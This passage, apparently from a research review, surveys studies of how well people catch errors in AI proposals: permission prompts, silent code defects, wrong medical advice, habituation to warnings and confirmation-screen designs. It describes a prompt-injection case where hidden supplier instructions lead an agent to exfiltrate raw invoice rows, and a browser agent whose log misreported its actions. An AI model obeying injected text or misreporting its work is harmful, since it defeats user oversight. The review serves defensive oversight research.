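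Standing rules did worst. Yan found that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 participants chose it for all four categories. Of the 245 cases of overreach this group faced, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants were asked about the other 199 and approved 133 of them.

The comparison in the table's last column is somewhat unfair, because people who objected strongly to the assistant reading private messages could choose "never" and would then not see that prompt, leaving more permissive people to answer it. This cannot explain the whole difference, because 60.4% of all 245 cases went ahead, whichever route they took, compared with 40.3% among people who decided on every action.

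Yan's data don't show why. People who had just written rules may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk. They may also have trusted the assistant more after watching it handle some actions alone. Before the simulated day began, participants had answered questions about similar examples. In 56 cases, a participant had said that the assistant should never do such a thing, but then chose "ask" as the rule and was asked to approve the action. Participants approved it in 24 of those cases.

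Both actions that involved private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking anything useful. Participants could not have known this when they wrote their rules, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". That choice was reasonable, but it meant their protection depended entirely on how they answered when asked. The same is true for a user of the mail application who chooses "ask" for events with guests.

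The rules also saved less time than you would expect from the number of prompts. Participants who wrote rules spent an average of 129 seconds writing them and answering prompts, compared with 142 seconds for those who decided on everything, and this difference could be due to chance. The saving might grow over many days, because people write the rules only once. Participants felt about equally in control under all three arrangements, so their sense of control did not reflect how much overreach they had stopped.

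Yan, the study's only author, had no access to an institutional ethics board, so the study had no formal ethics review. Participants gave consent, and the simulation touched no real accounts. The missing review doesn't bias the figures, but it removes an outside check on how Yan treated participants. Yan registered the measures and exclusion rules before collecting the data, which limits the freedom to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

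The way people were recruited could have affected the results more directly. The study first assigned people to the three groups at random, but Yan then recruited more people for the rules group alone, so later participants may have differed from earlier ones. Among the 94 usable participants from before that change, the rules group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on everything, compared with 20 points in the full sample. The late recruits therefore did not create the difference, although only 16 people in the earlier sample had written rules. The gap between the rules group and the group helped by a model is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

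### Checking work that looks finished

A person can also accept an agent's work after it is done, by handing it on. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, such as writing a function that adds up members' charges and subtracts their refunds. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could read the code, edit it, test it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. They handed the code over when they were satisfied.

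In each round of three tasks, one of the agent's solutions was correct. Another had a silent defect, which broke a stated requirement but passed the automatic checks. The third had a visible defect that made the checks fail. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants corrected 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 people noticed that the billing function ignored refunds, but only one of 12 noticed that a timetable function merged classes that ran back to back. The rate also rose with skill in Python, from 17% among the six beginners to 39% among the 23 intermediate programmers and 57% among the seven advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

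Most people did check the code. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the compulsory checks, and Dissanayake and colleagues followed how far it got them:

- In 40 cases, they examined something specific to the task's requirements. In most of the others, they reran the supplied example or told the agent to check its own work.
- In 35 cases, this produced evidence that exposed the defect.
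- In 30 cases, they recognised what the evidence meant.
- In 26 cases, they then fixed the defect. They fixed two more without a targeted check.

People failed in more cases when choosing what to check than at any later stage. For the billing function, a test with a cancelled charge would look fine, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would expose the fault, because the total should be zero. The mail application has the same problem on a smaller scale. A user may confirm that the dinner has the right guest and restaurant but never compare the day with the email.

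Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had missed a defect. They missed 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indicator, at least when comparing ratings from the same person. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness almost one point higher for the one they caught.

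The researchers also looked for signs that software could use to detect how well someone was checking, and had participants wear glasses that tracked their gaze. Across all the tasks, those who corrected a defect shifted their gaze less often than those who did not, with 147 fixations a minute compared with 167. But the 16 people who caught one defect and missed one shifted their gaze more often when they caught the defect, so fixation rate may reflect differences between people more than how well they are checking. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish corrected defects from missed ones.

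Participants were not typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they corrected the defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. They also took longer when they corrected it, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, though they presumably spent some of the extra time on the repair. An application that treated clicks and keystrokes as a sign of attention could easily rank less attentive reviewers above more attentive ones.

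Visible failures may have briefly sharpened people's attention. Participants corrected 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the catch rates before and after a visible failure were otherwise almost the same, at 39% and 40%. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

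The 39% is also an average of two rounds. Participants corrected 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their first three solutions. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap, so they checked more thoroughly. Practice may also have helped. The first-round figure is probably closer to what people do when nobody has told them about a mistake, though even in that round two of every three solutions contained a fault.

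### Why the catch rates differ

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 actions, half of them malicious. The 20 volunteers who used a conventional approval prompt with a short description of the action refused 54 of 120 malicious actions (45%) and 10 of 120 harmless ones.

| Who decided | Catch rate | Good actions refused | How common bad actions were | What people read |
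|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers in a coding study | 13.6% | Not reported | One per session | Commands |
| People outside software, deciding on every action | 59.6% | 5.9% | 7 of 18 | Plain sentences |
| Volunteers with a conventional prompt | 45% | 8.3% | 6 of 12 | Short descriptions |
| Programmers facing silent defects | 39% | Not comparable | 2 of 6 tasks, plus 2 visible failures | Code |

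Session length explains little of the gap between the first two rows. Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands, about 43 points below Yan's participants. If fatigue caused all of the later decline, it would account for about three points of the gap. Habituation could still matter, because people who use coding agents every day may already be used to the prompts when a session starts.

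Rarity is a stronger candidate explanation. Yan's participants met overreach in nearly two of every five prompts and soon had reason to expect more, while Anthropic's testers could answer dozens of harmless prompts before the single bad one. Yan's three groups allow a rough check, because the arrangements changed the share of prompts that involved overreach. It was 39% for people who decided on everything, 52% for those with rules and 70% for those helped by a model. Their refusal rates were 60%, 33% and 54% respectively, so people did not catch more overreach when it was more frequent. But the groups differed in other ways too, and overreach was common in all three, so these results don't show what happens when one prompt in 50 is bad. The paper on the study of volunteers recommends that future experiments vary the share of bad prompts.

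Wording probably matters as well. Readers can tell what "Read your private messages" means, but the harmful part of a command may be in an option they don't know. Still, catch rates for commands aren't always as low as 13.6%. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on an online game in which people judged such commands over 40,000 plays. They caught about two thirds of the threats, slightly more than Yan's participants did with plain sentences. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the players chose to take part and presumably expected to find dangerous commands. But it suggests that many people can recognise a bad command when they are looking for one.

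Anthropic's testers were not looking for problems, since they had a coding task and the prompts interrupted it. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions, "like supervising a new assistant", and gave them nothing else to do. This difference may matter as much as rarity. Everyday use is usually more like the coding study, because people open their mail to answer it and treat a proposal about a dinner as something to clear out of the way.

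The difference in how the studies defined a bad action should have had the opposite effect. Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands, while users might have welcomed some of the actions Yan counted as overreach. Among people who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, which is hard to call careless. Leaving out that one action raises the group's catch rate from 59.6% to about 68%. The game had a similar problem: whether an agent can safely read the user's shell configuration file depends on whether the user keeps secret keys there, and the prompt doesn't include that information. scalex.dev agrees that several of its prompts were ambiguous because they lacked context.

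Catch rates differed more between actions within one study than between the two studies. In Yan's study, participants who decided on every action refused the airport call 12% of the time and a public post about their travels 79% of the time. Catch rates for the silent defects ranged from 8% to 75%. A catch rate therefore depends on the particular errors as much as on the people reviewing them, and a designer who applies one figure to every kind of proposal could be far off.

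Expertise does not explain the gap in any simple way, since people outside the software industry did much better than professional testers. Careful review of code is also not a sign of careful review of actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The 39% for silent defects may therefore be a poor guide to how the same programmers would treat a permission prompt.

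Knowing about the danger did not help much either. Developers in the survey who were aware of security or privacy problems approved actions without close review more often than other developers, perhaps because they use agents more. In an experiment with 303 people, Li, Dai and colleagues (*Are You Sure?*, 2026) simulated agents that an attacker had turned against their users, and participants who were aware of the risk often failed to protect themselves.

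Together, the studies can rule out session length as the main reason for the gap, but they cannot separate the effects of rarity, wording and the presence of another task, because all three changed together. An experiment could separate them by giving everyone the same bad actions and varying one factor at a time. Testing rarity would require the most decisions. If 400 people each answer 100 prompts, of which one is bad, only 400 of the 40,000 decisions measure the catch rate, enough to estimate a rate near 13.6% to within about three percentage points either way. Making half the prompts bad yields far more information per person, which helps explain why experiments so often use a proportion of bad prompts that users would not meet in practice.

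## Experiments on wrong suggestions and repeated warnings

Experiments on doctors, phone users and people searching images come closer to isolating individual causes of missed errors than the agent studies do. The participants and errors differ from those of a mail application, so only some of the results apply to a person accepting a tag or a calendar event.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

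Skitka, Mosier and Burdick helped to establish the idea of automation bias in the 1990s by studying people who worked with automated aids. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey brought together research from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they distinguished automation bias from complacency, a tendency to rely on automated advice, and explained both by how people divide their attention. By this explanation, people check less when something else needs their attention, as the coding task did for Anthropic's testers.

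Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave some doctors deliberately wrong advice from a language model. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the doctors and planted clinically significant errors in three of the six cases for the other half. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

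The doctors who received unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose advice contained planted errors. Average scores on a broader measure of diagnostic reasoning were 84.9% and 73.3%. Only three of the second group's six recommendations were wrong, so the difference between the groups on those three cases was larger than the averages suggest. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the gap in correct first diagnoses on the cases with errors was about 29 percentage points.

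Some of that gap is probably not automation bias. The comparison group had good advice on all six cases, while the other doctors got misleading advice on three of them and so had no good advice for those cases. A doctor who spotted a planted error but then misdiagnosed the case without help would still widen the gap. A third group with no advice would have shown how much harm came from following the errors. All the doctors in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it didn't make them immune to wrong advice.

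Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided the first problem by recording each doctor's opinion before showing any advice. Their 46 participants, dermatology doctors from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the doctor saw a reply from an assistant built on the model Llama-4 Scout, along with the guidelines, textbooks or case reports it cited. The doctor judged whether each source supported the reply and could then change their answer.

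The assistant's advice raised the doctors' share of right answers from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 wrong answers becoming right and 23 right ones becoming wrong. In 48 cases, the doctor started with the right answer and the assistant gave a wrong one. Doctors kept their answer in 31 of these cases (64.6%) and changed it in 17.

Subtracting the published counts gives another 44 cases in which the doctor and the assistant both started out wrong. The doctor didn't reach the right answer in any of them. Including the 48 cases above, doctors ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the advice was wrong, or 34%. This is the share of errors they corrected, and it could understate the catch rate as defined earlier, because some doctors may have rejected the advice in favour of a different wrong answer.

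The same counts suggest that the doctors sometimes trusted the assistant too little as well as too much. The assistant was right in 644 of 736 cases (87.5%), so the doctors would have scored higher by copying every answer. Their final answers were wrong in 67 cases where its advice was right and 61 where its advice was wrong. Making them more suspicious of all its advice might have reduced the second number but increased the first.

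### When a source seems to agree

Doctors in the same study were much worse at resisting wrong advice when they thought a cited source supported it. They kept their own right answer in 8 of 23 such cases (34.8%), compared with 23 of 25 cases (92%) where no source seemed to support the advice. Doctors who had started out wrong were also more likely to adopt the right answer when a source seemed to support it (76.9% versus 34%).

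It was sensible to pay attention to the sources. On questions that three doctors rated, the assistant was right 92.9% of the time when a majority of them saw support in at least one source, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. Because such a clue is usually reliable, it does the most damage in the few cases where it misleads.

Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supporting sources at random, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. Wrong answers may be more plausible when the assistant can find a passage that supports them, and doctors who are already wavering may read a source more generously. With 23 cases, the true share who would resist could be anywhere from about 17% to 53%.

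The finding still strengthens the earlier case for showing the sender beside any line quoted from an email. The subscription line in the client's monthly update is quoted accurately but supports a wrong tag. The sender's name gives the reviewer a piece of evidence the model didn't choose.

### What a user knows beforehand

Studies of medical AI can make automation bias look rare by counting it as a share of all decisions. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images was above or below 25%. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, which the paper reports as an automation bias rate of about 7%. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors gave up 17 correct answers after wrong advice. That is only 2.3% of all decisions, but 35% of the cases in which a doctor was right at first and then received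 wrong advice.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports an even smaller share, with only 12 of 5,264 readings (0.2%) meeting the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. But the model was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 readings, so at least one in ten of its errors did harm. As with the approval rate, a low rate of harm can be due more to the model's accuracy than to careful reading.

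*Stuck on Suggestions* is also one of the few sources of evidence on time pressure. Experts abandoned correct judgements after wrong advice about 7% of the time, whether or not they were rushed, but their estimates were further from the truth when they were. This evidence is weak because the researchers had too little data left for their planned statistical analysis and relied on descriptive figures. The finding about larger errors is relevant to an event's time, which can be off by an hour or a week, but not to a tag, which is either right or wrong.

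Mail users differ from these doctors mainly in what they know before they see the proposal. A user knows who their clients are, so for most tags they are like a doctor who already has the right answer. For the dinner, they may not have read the email, in which case they have no answer of their own. Chanda and colleagues also made every doctor commit to an answer before seeing the advice. An application shows its proposal first, which probably makes a wrong one easier to accept.

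Other differences favour the mail user. A user can usually settle the day of a dinner by reading one email, while a hard diagnosis may stay uncertain even after careful thought. The doctors' expertise didn't protect them when a question was beyond them. Neither experiment put a patient at risk, so doctors might check more carefully in practice, just as a user might check an invitation to an important client more carefully than a lunch invitation.

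A closer match to the mail application is software that drafts replies to patients for a clinician to edit and send. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts, published between 2023 and 2025. In pilots at working clinics, nearly all the drafts needed editing before sending, and clinicians used few of them. Frequent editing suggests that clinicians were reading the drafts, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes they caught. A doctor could shorten a draft and still leave in a wrong dose. In Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*, the researcher Bitterman warns that clinicians could miss harmful errors as they rely more on these models.

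### How attention to a warning wears off

The doctors' experiments were too short to show how reviewing proposals for months affects a reviewer. The best evidence on the effects of repetition comes from computer security warnings. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at these warnings in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply by the second time a person saw a warning and kept falling after that.

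A single session can't show whether attention recovers after a rest, so Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 15 people at the same time of day on five consecutive days (*Tuning Out Security Warnings*, 2018). Each day, the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated how serious each warning was. Twenty warnings appeared four times a day and always looked the same. Another twenty also appeared four times a day, but each time with a different variation, such as a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The rest of the images showed ordinary software, including 20 new ones every day.

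The researchers measured attention through brain responses and eye movements. When a person has seen an image before, the brain regions that process it usually respond less, and the person's eyes stop at fewer points on it. An eye tracker can count these stops, called fixations. The researchers used brain responses to new images as a baseline to separate habituation from fatigue, because fatigue should weaken responses to new and repeated images alike.

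Attention fell quickly and recovered only partly overnight. The average number of fixations was 9.1 on the first day, 8.1 on the second and 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, each repetition reduced the count by about a quarter of a fixation, for a total drop of roughly 0.76 between the first and fourth showing. About 0.37 came back overnight, so roughly half of each day's loss carried over to the next. The brain scans also showed recovery between the earlier days, but no reliable recovery by the fifth.

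Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline in attention but didn't stop it. With each repetition, people made about 0.31 fewer eye fixations on warnings that stayed the same and about 0.20 fewer on warnings that varied. Attention didn't recover more overnight for the varied warnings than for the unchanged ones.

People whose eyes fixate on a warning fewer times may still respond correctly, because they may recognise it at a glance. Vance and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, in which students installed and ranked three apps a day on their own phones for three working weeks. The apps came from a store that the researchers had built but claimed to have no connection with. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that requested any of four permissions, including those to delete photos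 or charge a credit card. They had also tested the students on these four permissions and warned them that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

The 102 students in the analysis saw fewer than five permission lists a day, or about 70 over three weeks. At the start, they refused 87% of the apps with a forbidden permission. After three weeks, students who always saw the list in the same design refused 55%, while those who saw changing designs refused 76%. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional list lowered the odds of refusal by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the changing ones.

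Ignorance doesn't explain well why the students accepted the apps, since they had passed a quiz on the forbidden permissions. Rarity doesn't either, since 37% of the lists contained a bad request.

A third explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that the students learned not to worry about the forbidden permissions because none of the apps did any harm. Vance and colleagues call this the "crying wolf" effect and point out that it should have affected both groups equally. The difference in design is therefore a good explanation for the 21-point gap between the groups at the end. But refusals also fell by 11 points among students who saw changing designs, and the reason is unclear. These students may have habituated more slowly, stopped believing in the danger or lost interest in an assigned task.

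Rest may have helped in the field too. The odds that a student would refuse a risky app were about 2.2 times as high after a break of at least a day. However, the estimate is imprecise and is statistically significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test.

### From permission lists to tags and events

The fixed permission list resembles a confirmation card in a mail application because both keep the same frame while their contents change. If a user's catch rate for calendar events fell from 87% to 55%, the loss prevented by each question in the earlier example would fall from 157 to 99 seconds. That would still justify the five seconds the question takes, but habituation would reduce the benefit by almost a minute per event. Varying the card's design would recover about 38 seconds of that.

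Those figures depend on users recognising an error as easily as the students recognised one of four forbidden phrases. A red border may make someone look at "Thursday, 7:00 a.m.", but they still have to compare it with the email. Changing the card's design would do little to help people who look but check the wrong thing, as many did in the earlier study of silent defects.

People can also miss a change in the text of a familiar message. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, who showed people a message repeatedly in quick succession and then altered its contents. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. Anthropic's test similarly put new text in one familiar prompt, so some testers may have approved the dangerous command without noticing the change.

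*The Fog of Warnings* describes three experiments, two of them in the field, on how habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings. People who are used to the notifications also respond less to the warnings, and this can happen even if they know the difference between the two. The effect was smaller when the warnings looked different or had to be answered in a different way.

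This is a reason not to use the same card for tags and events. A user who taps the same button for 200 harmless tags may also tap it for an event with guests. The application could show such events in another layout and ask for a different action, such as choosing the day from two options. Varying the tag cards as well would weaken that contrast, and animated cards or moving buttons would make a two-second question slower and more annoying. Moving buttons can work when the stakes are high enough. Vance and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which people in risky situations ignored a warning less often when its buttons appeared in random positions.

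### Errors that seldom appear

Reviewers may also miss more errors because errors are rare. In visual search experiments, people look for a target among other objects and say whether it is there. Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear.

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, gives one reason to expect this. Suppose that each proposal looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, and that this impression can be expressed as a number. Good proposals score 0 on average and wrong ones score s, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A larger s means that errors are easier to tell apart from good proposals. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low should refuse a proposal when its score exceeds

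s/2 + (1/s) · ln[((1 − w)/w) · (F/M)].

Here w is the share of proposals that are wrong, F is the loss from refusing a good proposal and M is the loss from accepting a wrong one. As w falls, the limit rises, so a proposal has to look more suspicious before it makes sense to refuse it.

The table applies the formula with s set to 2. The numbers are invented and don't come from Wolfe's experiments.

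| Share of proposals that are wrong | Catch rate if both mistakes cost the same | Catch rate if a missed error costs 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 99% |
| 5% | 32% | 85% |
| 1% | 10% | 58% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 17% |

The reviewer in this example never gets tired, bored or careless and judges proposals equally well in every row. The catch rate falls only because a slightly odd proposal is still probably right when nearly all proposals are right. An experiment in which half the proposals are wrong could therefore lead a designer to expect too high a catch rate in a product where one in 100 is wrong.

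The remaining errors of a more accurate model may thus be harder to catch. In the last column, a fall in the error rate from 5% to 1% removes 80% of the errors, but the number the reviewer misses falls by only about 45%, from 76 to 42 per 10,000 proposals. The user is still better off with the more accurate model, but the confirmation step contributes less. Its contribution shrinks faster than the earlier rule implied, because that rule kept the catch rate fixed as the model improved. For calendar events with an error rate of one in 1,000, the table's catch rate of 17% means that each question prevents a loss of 0.6 seconds, down from the earlier 2.9.

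As a model improves, its remaining errors may also look more like correct proposals. If a new model stops making obvious mistakes but still tags the client's update as a newsletter, s falls along with w. Lowering s from 2 to 1.5 in the 1% row reduces the catch rate from 58% to 38%. Improvement doesn't have to lower s, since a model could get better at subtle cases and still fail badly on an email with hidden instructions.

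The medical experiments can't show how much the rarity of wrong AI suggestions matters. The lung pathology model was wrong in 2.3% of readings, while Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of one group's cases, but the two trials also differed in their tasks, readers and measures of harm.

Visual search also differs from reading a proposal. Someone searching a cluttered image has to decide when to stop looking, and has reason to stop early if they expect to find nothing. A proposed tag requires little searching because the sender, subject and tag fit on one line. A proposed event has a day, a start, an end, a place and perhaps guests, and the user has to check each against the email. The risk of stopping early is therefore greater with events, especially for someone in a hurry.

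Higher stakes should make a reviewer more willing to refuse, as the last column shows, but only if the reviewer knows which proposals are high-stakes. Knowing the right answer beforehand helps more. With s at 4 instead of 2, the catch rate in the last column would be 95% when 1% of proposals are wrong and still 85% when 0.1% are. For a user who recognises the client's address at once, s may be roughly 4 when the proposal is a wrong "Newsletter" tag. It is unlikely to be that high when the proposal is the new time of a dinner and the user hasn't read the email.

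## Experiments on helping reviewers catch more

An experiment on a new confirmation step should report wrongful rejections as well as the catch rate, because reviewers can catch more errors just by becoming more suspicious of everything, without getting better at telling right proposals from wrong ones. Time also matters because people abandon checks that take too long, and confidence matters because people who feel sure have little reason to look again. These four outcomes often moved in different directions in the experiments below.

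### Mistakes that a full log did not reveal

Agents that work in a web browser usually list their steps so the user can check them. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of how well people find mistakes this way, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, showed its plan, screenshots, each action and summaries of groups of actions.

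In the first study, participants had the agent do three tasks at once: put a pizza in an online cart, collect tuna recipes, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The aquarium answer was wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. Most often (for six participants), the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. Only two of the 12 participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price.

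The recipe list was wrong in five of ten attempts and the pizza order in one of nine. In the pizza case, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart held two.

Participants found the log long and repetitive, but shortening it would not have fixed every problem. The pizza log was wrong about what the agent had done. The assumption about residency was not an action, so it had no natural place in a list of actions. Some participants also noticed a problem and did nothing about it. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

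The second study tested three shorter displays of finished work, which the researchers made by hand. One was a flowchart of the main steps, and another was a short text with links to screenshots. The third, a specification, listed the assumptions the agent had made and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement it had met. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. For right answers, the figures were 92%, 83% and 100%. Participants took longest with the specification, averaging 525 seconds per answer compared with about 390 for each of the other displays.

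Participants made 15 correct judgements out of 23 with the specification and 9 with the flowchart, but each display came with its own tasks, so easier tasks could explain the difference. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a reasonable process, such as opening the client's email, finding the dinner and updating the event, and still enter the wrong time, such as 7 a.m.

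### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the full log and linked each requirement and assumption to the steps and screenshots behind it. A green tick marked a requirement that the agent had met, a yellow question mark one whose status was unknown, and a red cross one that the evidence contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary log and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows of this table were calculated from the published averages.

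| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after catching an error (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

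Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful gain. All of the gain came from the two correct answers that people rejected when using the ordinary log. The catch rate did not change.

The last two rows show why this is a warning. With the ordinary log, people who accepted a wrong answer were 1.4 points less confident than people who accepted a right one. That doubt is useful because it can send someone back to the aquarium's website before they pay. With the new display, people were about equally confident in both cases, so their confidence was no longer a sign of a possible error. A company that tested only whether people worked faster and felt surer would conclude that the display was an improvement.

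The researchers suggest that the green ticks may be partly responsible. They based the ticks on the agent's own log, so a requirement wrongly logged as met still got a tick. A mail application that misread a message and put a tick next to "Thursday, 7:00 a.m." would have the same problem, because the tick would come from the same misreading as the proposal. A stated assumption, such as "No end time given, so I assumed two hours", shows the user what to check. The study tested the ticks and assumptions together, so it can't confirm this difference.

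The study had only 12 participants, so its results are also uncertain. The time saved in catching errors could be due to chance, and the rise in misplaced confidence is barely statistically significant. Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life.

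### Showing what an action would complete

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested whether people catch more problems if the screen shows how the pending action relates to the agent's earlier ones. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor.

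The experiment used four screens. The first was the conventional prompt mentioned earlier, which briefly describes the action. The second showed the exact tool, file and recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of all the agent's steps.

The fourth, which the researchers call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but arranged them differently. It quoted the user's instruction at the top and put the file's history beside the pending transfer. Text just above the buttons showed that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The screen didn't flag this as breaking the instruction, so the reviewer had to judge that. The reviewer could also open the log entries that supported the text.

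The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media, and 20 used each screen. The table's last column gives the Brier score, the average squared gap between how confident people were and whether they were right. Lower is better, and someone who always said "50%" would score 0.25.

| What the screen showed | Bad actions caught | Good actions rejected | Median time | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
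| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 0.210 |
| Exact action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 0.187 |
| Exact action, instruction and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 0.164 |
| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 0.143 |

From the first screen to the last, the catch rate rose by 31 points and wrongful rejections rose by 6. Greater suspicion alone would not produce increases of these sizes. In the signal detection model from the previous section, s measures how easily people tell good proposals from bad ones, and these increases correspond to a rise in s from about 1.3 to 1.8.

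Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Participants approved 66 of 120 malicious actions with the short description, 39 with the full log and 29 with the ledger. The adjusted difference between the last two is 7.9 points in the ledger's favour, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points in its favour to 3.8 against it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* therefore gives stronger evidence for showing the history than for any particular way of arranging it. Where a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 malicious actions with either screen. The researchers suspect that one sentence is too short to convey such a chain.

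Confidence became more accurate in the ledger study but less accurate in the browser study. One possible reason is that the ledger drew its statement from a separate record of the agent's actions rather than the agent's own account, and gave no verdict. But the volunteers saw only correct statements, while the browser study included some incorrect ticks. The ledger has not been tested with incorrect statements, and the researchers say the next study should use deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries.

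The ledger took a median of 17 seconds longer than the short description, and people found it more demanding. Suppose a wrong event wastes an hour and a user who rejects a correct one spends half a minute typing it in. Under the rule for small writes, the ledger would then be worth the extra time if more than about one event in 60 were wrong. It would never be worth it for a tag that takes ten seconds to fix. These estimates assume the ledger would help as much when bad proposals are rare, which can't be determined from an experiment in which half the proposals were bad.

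### Thinking before seeing the suggestion

Another approach, cognitive forcing, changes what people have to do before they decide, without changing the information they see. It interrupts a quick judgement to make them think analytically. Medicine already used it, for example in checklists and deliberate pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI suggestions in *To Trust or to Think*.

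They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for one with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained it, but in a quarter of the questions it picked out the wrong ingredient. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom worked with two of the designs under study. Three of the designs used cognitive forcing:

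- People decided first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while the screen said that the AI was processing the image.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

When the suggestion was wrong, people who saw it immediately rejected it 36% of the time. Cognitive forcing raised this to 52%. Some people rejected the suggestion but still picked a wrong ingredient, so the share of correct answers was lower, rising from 8% to 27%. People who worked without AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. The three designs did not differ measurably from one another.

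Over all the questions, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with cognitive forcing and 56% without it. Since they did much better on the quarter of questions where the AI's suggestion was wrong, they must have done somewhat worse on the rest. The published averages imply a drop from about 72% to 67% when the suggestion was right. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do.

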